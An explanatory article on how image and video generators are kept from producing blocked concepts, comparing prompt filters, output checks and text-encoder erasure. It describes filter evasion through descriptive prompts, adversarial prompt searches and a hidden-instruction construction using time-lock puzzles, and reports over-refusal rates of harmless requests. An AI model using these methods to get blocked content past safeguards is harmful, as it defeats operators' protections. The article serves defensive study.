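# Why filtering prompts does not control what image and video generators represent internally

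## How a text-to-image generator works and where it can be controlled

A text-to-image generator turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. Most current generators, including Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the internet and only lightly sorted. As a result, the models learn to draw things that someone may want to block, such as a living painter's style, a copyrighted character, a private person's face or sexual images. Researchers call anything of this kind a concept.

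A company can try to block a concept by refusing prompts that ask for it or by changing the model. These measures act on different parts of the system, all of which also process a harmless prompt such as "a cat on a red chair".

### From words to vectors

The prompt first enters the text encoder, a neural network trained on text. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or special markers such as end-of-text and padding. A short word like "cat" is usually one token, but many words are split into several. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that T5, a widely used encoder, splits about 32% of the words in a standard set of image captions.

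The encoder then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding tokens. The vector for "chair" after "red" differs from the vector for "chair" after "blue". If $p$ is the prompt and $\tau$ the encoder, the result is

$$c = \tau(p),$$

a table with one row for each token. The early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP, an encoder that learned by matching pictures to captions. Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP encoders with T5, and the FLUX.2 klein model uses Qwen3, a large language model. CLIP and T5 spread the information about a concept over the tokens in different ways. Developers usually take the encoder ready-made and leave its parameters alone while they train the rest of the system.

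The image model seems to need surprisingly little of the information in these vectors. Spingarn and colleagues replaced each token's vector with an average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. The average keeps the word's meaning and position but loses all information about the neighbouring words. Three generators (Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 schnell and FLUX.2 klein) still produced pictures that an automated judge rated about as highly as those from the full vectors. They could even distinguish "a white box on a black box" from the reverse. The image model, which also has to supply what a cat looks like, therefore seems to determine largely on its own that the chair is red and the cat is not.

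### From noise to a picture

The second network, the denoiser, works on compressed images rather than pixels, which saves a great deal of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. In this design, an image encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses a picture $x$ into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns latents back into pictures.

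For training, developers take the latent of a captioned picture and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon .$$

Here $t$ is the step number, from 0 (clean) to $T$ (almost pure noise), and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture is left at step $t$. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, receives the noisy latent, the step number and the text vectors, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error:

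$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,p,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(p)) \rVert^2\,\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures, captions, noise and steps. No term in this formula refers to cats or any other concept. The denoiser learns what cats look like only because this helps it predict the noise on cat pictures, so nobody assigns "cat" to particular parameters that an engineer could later look up and delete.

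To generate a picture, the program draws a latent of pure noise, $z_T$. This starting noise is the seed. At each step the denoiser predicts the noise, and $\hat\epsilon$ stands for that prediction. Solving the mixing formula for the clean latent gives an estimate of the finished result,

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \hat\epsilon\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right),$$

and the program then moves to a slightly less noisy latent:

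$$z_{t-1} = \hat z_0\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}} + \hat\epsilon\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}.$$

At each step, the program removes all the predicted noise and puts back a little less than it took out. After the last step, the decoder produces the picture, $\mathcal{D}(z_0)$. This rule, called DDIM, adds no new randomness, so the same model, text vectors and seed always give the same result (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *TINA+*). A new seed gives a different cat on a different red chair. Experimenters rely on this repeatability when they hold the seed fixed and change one other thing.

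The broad content of the picture settles before the details. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) ran object detectors on FLUX.1-dev's intermediate estimates. The detection results for whether a named object was present matched the finished picture in only 41% of cases in the early steps, but in 96.5% in the middle steps.

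Newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, use a variant called rectified flow, or flow matching. It mixes picture and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t\epsilon$, with $t$ between 0 and 1. The denoiser predicts the direction from picture to noise, $v = \epsilon - z_0$, and each generation step moves the opposite way: $z_{t-\Delta t} = z_t - \Delta t\, v_\theta(z_t,t,c)$. Esser, Kulal and colleagues showed in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) that this training objective is noise prediction with a different weighting of the steps, so the account above still applies.

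One more ingredient makes the picture follow the prompt closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed blanking out the caption for a random share of the training examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. During generation the program makes both predictions at each step and combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing).$$

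The symbol $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt and $w$ is the guidance strength. At $w=0$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction. Larger values push the latent further from what the model would produce without a prompt, which makes the images less varied. DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). A denoiser trained this way can also generate images from an empty prompt, in which case the seed alone determines what appears and a prompt filter has no text to check.

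### How the words reach the picture

The text vectors influence the latent through attention layers. Each layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

In the cross-attention of older generators, every position in the unfinished image has a query (a row of $Q$), and every text token has a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$). The layer scores each query against every key and divides the scores by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key, to keep them moderate. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the image position receives the weighted average of the values. Where an ear is forming, the query might match the key for "cat" strongly and the key for "chair" weakly, so the position receives mostly the value for "cat".

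Keys and queries determine where information goes, and values carry the content. In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) took FLUX, a joint-attention generator, and swapped parts of the attention computation between a run generating a cat and one generating a dog. Swapping the values changed which animal appeared, while swapping the keys changed little.

Cross-attention passes information only from text to image, and the text vectors stay the same throughout denoising. The joint attention that Esser and colleagues introduced for Stable Diffusion 3 instead puts text and image tokens into one sequence, and both supply queries, keys and values. The attention weights then fall into four blocks: text attending to text, text to image, image to text, and image to image. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) explains that the block in which image tokens attend to text tokens plays the same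 role as cross-attention. Many designs also merge the two kinds of token more fully in later layers. *ImageTTS* (2026) describes FLUX.2 klein as having five transformer blocks that process text and image separately, followed by twenty in which all tokens share the same parameters.

Because the text tokens now receive information from the unfinished picture, tokens that never named the cat can end up holding information about it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found this happening in Qwen-Image. Its encoder is a chat model, so the program adds fixed tokens after each prompt to mark the end of the user's message. These tokens hold little information about the prompt when they leave the encoder, and swapping them between prompts barely changes the object in the picture. In the denoiser's first block, the image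 tokens take in the meaning of the prompt. In the second, the fixed tokens pick up the object's identity from the image tokens, and deeper layers use the information held in the fixed tokens.

### The points of control

Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, write the whole generator as

$$M = G \circ \tau ,$$

which means: apply the text encoder $\tau$ first, then $G$. Here $G$ stands for the denoiser, run through all its steps, together with the image decoder. The seed does not depend on the prompt, so the prompt can affect the picture only through the vectors $\tau(p)$. Let $h(c)$ be the probability, over random seeds, that $G$ draws a cat when it receives the vectors $c$. The probability that a prompt $p$ produces a cat is then $h(\tau(p))$. An operator can lower that number in several places.

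| Point of control | What the operator does | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves cat pictures out before training | The design of the networks |
| Prompt | Blocks or rewrites requests for cats with a prompt filter | $\tau$, $G$ and $h$ |
| Text encoder | Retrains $\tau$ so that prompts for cats give the vectors of a harmless substitute | $G$ and $h$ |
| Denoiser weights | Changes $\theta$, and with it $G$ and $h$ (weight-level erasure) | Usually $\tau$ |
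| Sampling | Alters the guidance, text vectors or attention during generation | All stored parameters |
| Output | Withholds finished pictures that an output check flags | Everything before the finished picture |

Controls differ mainly in whether they act on $h$. A prompt filter limits which prompts reach the model, and a text-encoder edit limits which vectors those prompts turn into. With either in place, a set of vectors that made $G$ draw a cat before would still do so. Weight-level erasure aims to change $h$, though it may lower $h$ for some vectors and leave it high for others. Leaving pictures out of the training data aims to keep $h$ low from the start. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that a higher proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data causes a model to produce more unsafe output, but that some unsafe output remained even after filtering.

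The points of control also differ in how easily a user can undo them. A company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce all six. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the user decides which extra code to run. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) points out that users can bypass controls on sampling by switching off the module that applies them. They can also switch off prompt filters and output checks.

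Not every generator fits the two-part formula neatly. Some produce an image piece by piece without denoising, though Zhou and colleagues note that text still enters these through attention. *VoT* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage in which a vision-language model first writes a plan of objects and layout for the denoiser to follow. That plan is another place where a concept can appear and where an operator could intervene.

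### Three senses of "represent"

People who disagree about whether a generator still "represents" a blocked concept often mean different things by the word.

The simplest meaning is that the model responds to the name, so $h(\tau(p))$ is high when a prompt asks for a cat. Developers can check this directly by generating pictures and counting cats, but the count is little evidence of anything else. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a model with "dog" erased typically answers a request for a dog with a coherent picture of something else. An ordinary model also tends to produce a coherent picture when given a string of random letters. The substitute picture could mean that the model has lost the concept, which Lu and colleagues call removal, or only that it steers away from the concept, which they call avoidance.

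"Represent" can also mean that the model's internal activity carries the concept. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, separates weaker and stronger versions of this claim. The weakest requires only that the activity correlate with the concept. A stronger version requires a format that later stages could easily use, and the strongest requires that they do use it. Baek and colleagues offer evidence for all of these versions. They trained simple classifiers on the activity of text tokens inside FLUX.1-dev to tell whether a named object was missing from the picture. The classifiers did little better than chance in the early layers, but the best one in the middle layers reached 91% accuracy. Strengthening the "missing" signal then brought absent objects back. The benchmark score rose from 0.81 to 0.92 for prompts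 with two objects and from 0.18 to 0.40 for prompts with six.

Correlation alone would have been much weaker evidence, because heavy attention to the word "cat" does not establish that the attention helps produce a cat. Li and colleagues tested Qwen-Image by switching off a quarter of its attention units during the late denoising steps, choosing those in which the image attended most to the words of the prompt. Accuracy on a test of requested objects fell by only 1.4 points.

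Finally, a model may represent a concept in the sense that some input makes it produce the concept, even if prompting with the concept's name does not. In the formula, this means there are vectors $c$ and a seed for which $G$ produces a picture of a cat. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that small diffusion models had this ability before they could respond to the matching prompt. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. For part of training, prompting failed, but directly changing a model's internal state produced the right picture. These were toy models that had not yet learned to respond, so they do not show what happens when a developer removes a response from a large model.

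Researchers look for this ability with recovery tests, which search for an input that brings the blocked concept back. The search must be limited, because Xiang and colleagues found that an unrestricted search for starting noise could make even an untrained, randomly initialised network reproduce a target picture. A recovered picture of a cat is therefore evidence about the model only to the extent that the search did not put the cat into the input.

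## The case for filtering prompts and checking outputs

A company can leave the generator as it is and rely on a prompt filter and an output check. Supporters of this approach argue that a company running the model on its own servers does not need to remove anything from the model, because users receive only the pictures that pass the checks.

Filters are inexpensive and quick to change. An operator can add a character's name to a blocklist in a day, without retraining the generator, and can keep the same filter when a new generator replaces the old one. Filters also don't reduce the quality of other pictures. Since $\tau$ and $G$ stay the same, a prompt that passes unchanged produces the same picture it would have produced without a filter.

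Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, chose an output check for this reason, and compared it with seven methods that retrain Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their check uses CLIP, which turns pictures as well as text into vectors. The filter that came with Stable Diffusion apparently flags a picture $x$ when its vector $v_x$ is similar enough to that of an unwanted concept $u$, so that $\cos(v_x, v_u)$ exceeds a threshold. Das and colleagues compare the picture with a harmless alternative $a$ as well, and flag it if

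$$\cos(v_x, v_u) > \cos(v_x, v_a).$$

The check then withholds a picture that is closer to "R2D2" than to "robot". All seven retraining methods did poorly on a standard set of prompts that tend to produce nudity or violence without naming either. Das and colleagues suggest that those methods depend on the unwanted word appearing in the prompt, whereas their check looks only at the picture. The check also made mistakes when a name was ambiguous. "Nemo" is both a cartoon fish and a ship's captain, and when it was the blocked phrase, the score for how well the system served harmless prompts was 0.37 out of 1. Changing the phrase to "Nemo fish" raised the score to 0.97.

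Filters can also apply different rules to different people. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the Sora video service blocked the likeness of any real person who had not consented, and applied stricter thresholds to users who might be under 18. If the model itself had lost the ability to draw a person's face, the service could not have generated that face even with the person's consent.

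### What hosted services run

OpenAI checks each request to ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, several times. A language model first refuses requests that break the company's policies. A second model, trained to reason about both text and pictures, then checks everything that goes into the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI tested this system on prompts written to produce forbidden images. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the system blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that the system would have shown. The share blocked varied widely by category. The system blocked 9.2% for political content, where 90.4% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, and 89.1% for sexual content, where only 10.4% did.

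These prompts were deliberately difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. But OpenAI says people create more than 3 billion images a week with its models, The Next Web reported. At that volume, even one miss per million images would mean about 3,000 misses a week.

To test Sora 2, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to fulfil every request, and measured how well the checks on video frames, captions and audio handled the results. The share of forbidden videos they caught ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. The test measured only whether forbidden videos would reach the user, on the assumption that the model can make them.

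Stricter checks also block more harmless requests. OpenAI (2025) measured this trade-off for the image generator in GPT-4o, using conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system avoided unsafe output in 95.5% of cases and wrongly refused in 5.9%. When the chat model could refuse requests too, the system avoided unsafe output in 97.1% of cases, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, a forum post from July 2026, a subscriber to a Google image service described the same kind of error: the service generated a smiling woman on a white background but refused a businesswoman in a modern office. The claim that filters leave quality intact is therefore true of the pictures people get, but less so of the service as a whole, because it refuses some harmless requests.

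### Google's block on Disney characters

In December 2025 Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of using Disney's copyrighted material without permission, both to train its models and in what the models produced, Haughton reported in *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*. Google then tightened its filters. Prompts that had easily produced Disney characters now led to a refusal message citing "concerns from third-party content providers", TechRadar reported in *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters*. But Haughton could still generate some Disney images with Gemini.

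Disney had meanwhile signed a deal that gave OpenAI's ChatGPT and Sora exclusive rights to generate its characters, according to Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation*. So the same picture could be forbidden on one service and licensed on another. This favours filters, because a company can change a filter when a contract changes, whereas restoring a character that had been removed from a model would take further training.

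But Google's filters addressed only the part of Disney's complaint about output. Disney raised the issue of training again in February 2026, in a letter accusing ByteDance of supplying its new video generator, Seedance 2.0, with a "pirated library" of Disney characters, according to ARY News' *ByteDance pledges to prevent unauthorised IP use on AI video tool*. ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards but did not explain how, the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) noted. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, replied that it needed "far more than general statements", according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). Better filters might satisfy a studio that objects to what users can obtain, but they cannot satisfy one that objects to what the model contains.

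### Describing a character without the name

A prompt filter uses only the prompt $p$, but the operator cares about $h(\tau(p))$, the probability that the generator draws the blocked concept in response. Filtering by a list of names works well if this probability is high only for prompts that contain a listed name.

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that generators often draw well-known characters that the prompt doesn't name. Most of their models drew Nintendo's Mario when asked for a "video game plumber". They tested five image models (Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-α, DeepFloyd IF and DALL·E 3) and one video model, VideoFusion, on 50 well-known characters from films, cartoons and games. For each character, they tried prompts that gave the name, a description of about 60 words that left the name out, or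 a few keywords. They then used GPT-4V, a model that can interpret pictures, to judge whether the character had appeared, and its judgments were 82.5% accurate.

Playground v2.5, the main model in the study, produced about 60% of the characters when prompted with their names and about 48% when prompted with descriptions. Five words that often appeared alongside a character's name in web captions worked almost as well as a full description, and twenty worked better. DALL·E 3 refused prompts that contained the names but still drew some of the characters from descriptions.

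Misspelled names, by contrast, generally did not produce the character. A filter that catches variant spellings would therefore have missed the main problem, which is that ordinary words also produce the character. Someone who wants a generic plumber for a game may get Mario without intending to, even though the prompt contains nothing that a filter could reasonably block.

These are old models, and the filters around today's services are much better at interpreting requests. A reasoning model can predict that a prompt for a video game plumber will probably produce Mario. But it has to predict how a different model will respond, for every character and every phrase that might produce one.

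### Rewriting the request

A service can rewrite a risky prompt instead of refusing it. For DALL·E, OpenAI used a language model to turn the user's words into a longer prompt that complied with company policy. He et al. simulated this step using GPT-4 and DALL·E's own instructions. When the original prompts were the characters' names, rewriting cut the number of characters detected in Playground v2.5's images from about 30 of the 50 to 14.

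The rewriter did not do better because it could remove a character's name and still describe the character. When asked for Mario, for example, it left out the name but described a man with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls, so a name filter that would have caught the original prompt would miss the rewritten one. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character also contained more of the associated keywords, an average of 0.67 compared with 0.39 in those that did not.

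He and colleagues then added a negative prompt, a list of things that the picture should not contain. It works through the guidance formula, with the vectors of the negative prompt, $c^-$, taking the place of the empty prompt:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^-).$$

Each step now pushes the latent away from what the model would draw for $c^-$. With the character's name and ten associated keywords as the negative prompt, the number of characters detected fell sharply in all five models that allow negative prompts:

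| Model | Characters detected with no intervention (of 50) | With rewriting and a negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 30.3 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| PixArt-α | 24.7 | 4.7 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 33.7 | 2.0 |
| VideoFusion (video) | 28.3 | 11.3 |

Users still got roughly what they had asked for. He and colleagues had a model judge whether each picture showed the general type of character requested, such as "a cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and this score stayed level or rose. Removing the character's name from the prompt and adding a negative prompt were both necessary. When the name remained, the same negative prompt reduced detections with Playground v2.5 from about 30 to only 21.

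This method depends on the generator's ability to draw the character. A negative prompt that names Mario steers away from Mario by subtracting the denoiser's prediction for that name, which would achieve little if the denoiser did not respond to it. The service also has to know which character to exclude. This is easy when the user names the character but harder when the user only describes it. He and colleagues assumed that the service knew the character, although they outline ways to automate the identification.

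Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, made the same assumption and got further. Their method, PREGen, rewrites the prompt in 20 slightly different ways, generates a picture $y_i$ from each with a negative prompt, and shows the user only the most typical of the $n = 20$ pictures:

$$y^{*} = \arg\min_{y_i}\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d(y_i, y_j).$$

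Here $d$ is the distance between two pictures' CLIP vectors. The idea is that most pictures of a man with a moustache don't look like Mario, so any that do will be far from the rest.

Chiba-Okabe and Su tested Playground v2.5, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion XL on the same 50 characters. Without intervention, prompting with a character's name produced 56% to 83% of the characters, depending on the model. Rewriting the prompt and adding a negative prompt reduced this to between 2.6% and 13.4%, and PREGen reduced it to between 0.6% and 6.6%. When the prompts were descriptions of about 50 words, rewriting with a negative prompt reduced the rate from about 27% to between 1.4% and 2.6%. PREGen reduced it to zero for two of the models and 2% for the third.

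The 27% rate for descriptions is well below the 48% that He and colleagues found, though both teams tested Playground v2.5. The choice of descriptions probably explains part of the gap. He and colleagues wrote 100 descriptions of each character, and the descriptions closest to the character's name in the text encoder's vectors produced 24 characters, while the furthest produced 16. Figures like these are best read as rough estimates for a particular set of prompts.

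PREGen has drawbacks too. The service generates 20 pictures to show one, although 10 worked about as well as rewriting with a negative prompt. The result may also stray from the details of the request. The method can backfire when the generator associates a phrase so strongly with a character that most of the pictures show it, because the most typical picture then shows the character. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that "Italian plumber" was such a phrase for Mario.

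### A theorem about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models no efficient prompt filter exists. They considered a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. Its developers can test prompts on the model while they build the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's parameters. It must accept nearly all the prompts from some harmless source, since a filter that rejects everything is useless.

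The theorem shows that for any source $S$ of harmless prompts with enough variety, there are a model and an attacker whose prompts make that model produce harmful output, yet the filter cannot distinguish those prompts from the harmless ones. If the filter accepts prompts from $S$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it accepts the attacker's prompts with probability at least $1-\delta-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

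The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but slow to solve, even with many processors. In the version that Ball and colleagues used, the attacker multiplies two large primes $a$ and $b$ to get $n$, picks a random number $r$, and takes as the solution

$$s = r^{2^k} \bmod n .$$

Without the primes, the only known way to find $s$ is to start with $r$ and square $k$ times in a row. The attacker knows the primes, so they can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent to $2^k \bmod (a-1)(b-1)$.

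The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with a key derived from the solution to a puzzle. The attacker can make the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random bits, and feeds them to a program that uses random bits to choose the words of harmless prompts. The resulting prompt reads like any other. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that lacks the time to solve the puzzle cannot detect that the prompt contains a hidden instruction.

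Two further theorems cover filters that may run longer than the model, as long as they run in polynomial time, the usual standard for an efficient program. These theorems need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or publish a public key. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts. It shows that if a watermark, a hidden mark in generated text, can survive a certain kind of editing, then a hidden instruction can survive a filter limited to that kind of editing.

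Ball and colleagues also proved a result about output checks. For every language model, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient check, even one that runs longer than the model, can tell them from the first model's outputs. The proof again relies on time-lock puzzles. The result matters only where harm is hard to judge because, as the researchers point out, an output check is trivial to build when harmful outputs are easy to recognize.

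The theorems have limited implications for image generators. They establish that unfilterable language models can exist, but Ball and colleagues concede that the one they constructed may be contrived. Nobody trains a denoiser to recover hidden bits and solve puzzles. The result may be more relevant to services in which a large language model interprets the request before the denoiser runs.

The main theorem also requires the filter to be weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that no one would keep an untrusted model if the filter were just as capable. That is a good argument for language models, where the filter could write the answers itself, but a poor one for image generators, because a classifier that recognises Mario may be unable to draw him. A company can therefore put a very capable language model in front of a comparatively simple image generator,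 and OpenAI's system is close to this. In practice, prompts that describe a plumber and produce Mario without naming him are a better reason to doubt prompt filters than the puzzle used in the theorem.

### When output checks make up the difference

Supporters of filtering have a good reply to the plumber: it does not matter how the user got Mario, because the output check examines the picture. Let $F(p)$ be 1 if the prompt filter accepts the prompt and 0 if it does not, and let $r$ now be the share of forbidden pictures that the output check catches. The probability that the user receives a forbidden picture is then

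$$F(p)\; h(\tau(p))\; (1-r).$$

A clever description can often get past the prompt filter and lead the model to generate an unwanted image, but an output check can still keep the chance of that image reaching the user low. The check also protects users who ask for a generic plumber and accidentally get a famous character.

Suppose that a description passes the filter, that it makes the generator draw Mario half the time, and that the check catches 95% of those pictures. Each attempt then has a 2.5% chance of producing a picture of Mario that gets past the check. If the misses were independent, 30 attempts would give a 53% chance of at least one such picture. A hosted service can also counter repeated attempts, because it can see all 30. For Sora 2, OpenAI used automated tools and human reviewers to find patterns of misuse, and penalised the users responsible.

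The case for filtering is strong for cartoon characters on a closed service. A character is visible in the picture, so the companion theorem about output checks hardly applies. The case is weaker where the harm depends on something outside the picture. For example, an image of a politician shaking hands may be a harmless illustration or part of a fraud. OpenAI acknowledged that some deceptive videos from Sora 2 would be highly contextual and hard for classifiers to detect, and relied partly on watermarks and other marks of origin.

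Prompt filters and output checks don't protect an open-weight model, because its users can switch both off. Nobody is watching for repeated attempts, and $h$ is as high as it was before the developer added the filters. Das and colleagues designed their check for a deployed service in which the user can only send prompts and receive pictures, and its protection depends on that arrangement. A developer who intends to publish a model, or who worries that someone might steal it, has to change the parameters of the text encoder or the denoiser, or the data used to train them.

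## The case for editing the text encoder

A developer who cannot rely on filters may be able to edit the text encoder instead of retraining the whole generator. The denoiser receives the prompt only as the text encoder's vectors, so if prompts for cats yield the same vectors as prompts for cushions, the denoiser receives no information that the user asked for a cat.

To edit the text encoder, the developer retrains it once and ships the new version in place of the old one. A user who enters a harmful prompt is then meant to get a harmless picture instead of a refusal, and generation takes no longer than before.

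### Why start with the encoder

The encoder has fewer parameters than the denoiser, so it is quicker to retrain, and retraining it may also be more effective. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied one erasure method, AdvUnlearn, to each network separately. They tested each version with prompts optimised to bring back sexual images and measured the attack success rate, the share of test images in which a detector finds the blocked concept. The rate was 64.8% after retraining the denoiser and 21.1% after retraining the encoder, with similar image quality.

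Information about a concept also seems to be more concentrated in the encoder than in the denoiser. Basu and colleagues traced which layers cause a visual attribute to appear, and found that only the first block of layers did so in the CLIP encoder, while the relevant parameters in the denoiser were spread over many layers. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) builds on these experiments.

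Lee and colleagues therefore retrain only the first block. They first pushed that block's own output towards random vectors, which badly damaged unrelated pictures. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their captions, fell from 0.310 to 0.187. They attribute this to early layers holding fragments that many concepts share. In their final method, they still change only the first block but judge the change by the encoder's final output.

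### Safe-CLIP, AdvUnlearn and DES

Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, stated the goal of an encoder edit as a pair of conditions. Let $p_c$ be a prompt for the concept, $p_a$ a harmless version of it (the anchor), $\tau$ the original encoder and $\tau'$ the edited one. Then

$$\tau'(p_c) \approx \tau'(p_a) \approx \tau(p_a).$$

The first condition makes the concept prompt's encoding resemble its anchor's. The second keeps the anchor's encoding the same, so that the unchanged denoiser can still work with it. Poppi and colleagues trained CLIP on 165,000 sets of safe and unsafe captions and pictures, then used the retrained model in Stable Diffusion 1.4. On a set of prompts from real users, the share of unsafe pictures fell modestly, from 35.7% to 22.2%.

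While training AdvUnlearn, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly searched for a change to the prompt that would bring the erased concept back, and retrained the encoder to resist it. After they erased Van Gogh's style, attacks succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 36% for ESD, a well-known method that retrains the denoiser. For churches, the rates were 6% and 60%. The repeated searches make training slow, at about 15 hours.

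In 2025 Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, cut this to about 90 seconds. Their method, DES, finds the safe prompt whose vector is least similar to that of each unsafe prompt, and subtracts the direction associated with the concept:

$$\text{target} = s^{*} - \lambda \frac{n}{\lVert n \rVert}.$$

Here $s^*$ is the vector of the chosen safe prompt, $n$ is the vector of the concept's name, and $\lambda$ sets how much to subtract. Training moves the unsafe prompt's vector to this target and keeps the vectors of safe prompts unchanged. It also gives the concept's name the vector of an empty prompt.

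Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, took the opposite approach and moved each unsafe concept to its nearest safe alternative, to disturb the encoder as little as possible. This recovered up to 8.0% in CLIP's classification accuracy over earlier methods, but it seems to protect an image generator poorly. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared defenses on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They measured an average attack success rate of 35.1% for SafeR-CLIP and 1.0% for DES, against 67.6% for the unedited model.

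### How Text Encoder Alignment works

Farashah and colleagues (2026) give the clearest argument for why editing the text encoder should work. Their method, Text Encoder Alignment (TEA), starts with pairs of prompts. To erase cats, a developer might pair "a cat on a red chair" with anchor prompts such as "a cushion on a red chair". In their main experiment, on sexual images, they had a language model write 50 concept prompts with five anchors each, giving 250 pairs.

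A small second network, the discriminator, then tries to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. It receives the vector of one token at a time and estimates the probability $q$ that the vector came from a concept prompt. Let $u_t$ be the vectors of the concept prompt's tokens and $a_t$ those of the anchor's. The discriminator learns by minimising

$$-\,\mathrm{avg}_t \log q(u_t) \;-\; \mathrm{avg}_t \log\bigl(1 - q(a_t)\bigr),$$

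which is small when $q$ is near 1 for concept prompts and near 0 for anchors. The encoder's training pushes the other way, minimising

$$-\lambda_1\, \mathrm{avg}_t \log\bigl(1 - q(u_t)\bigr) \;+\; \lambda_2\, \mathrm{avg}_t \bigl(1 - \cos(a_t, a_t^{0})\bigr).$$

The first term is small when the discriminator misclassifies concept prompts as anchors. The second is the preservation loss, where $a_t^0$ is the original encoder's vector for the same token. It stops the encoder from reducing the first term by moving the anchors towards the concept or by scrambling all its outputs. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance erasing the concept against preserving everything else.

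Training alternates between the two networks and takes about five seconds. Both kinds of prompt pass through the current version of the encoder. With fixed anchor vectors, the discriminator soon became so accurate that the encoder could no longer learn from the discriminator's errors. The discriminator also covers every token except padding, because restricting it to the words that name the concept left more of the concept recoverable.

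The anchors define what counts as harmless and need not include a substitute for the concept. When Farashah and colleagues built anchors by deleting the concept word without replacing it, the average attack success rate rose only from 1.1% to 2.5%.

### The bound on concept risk

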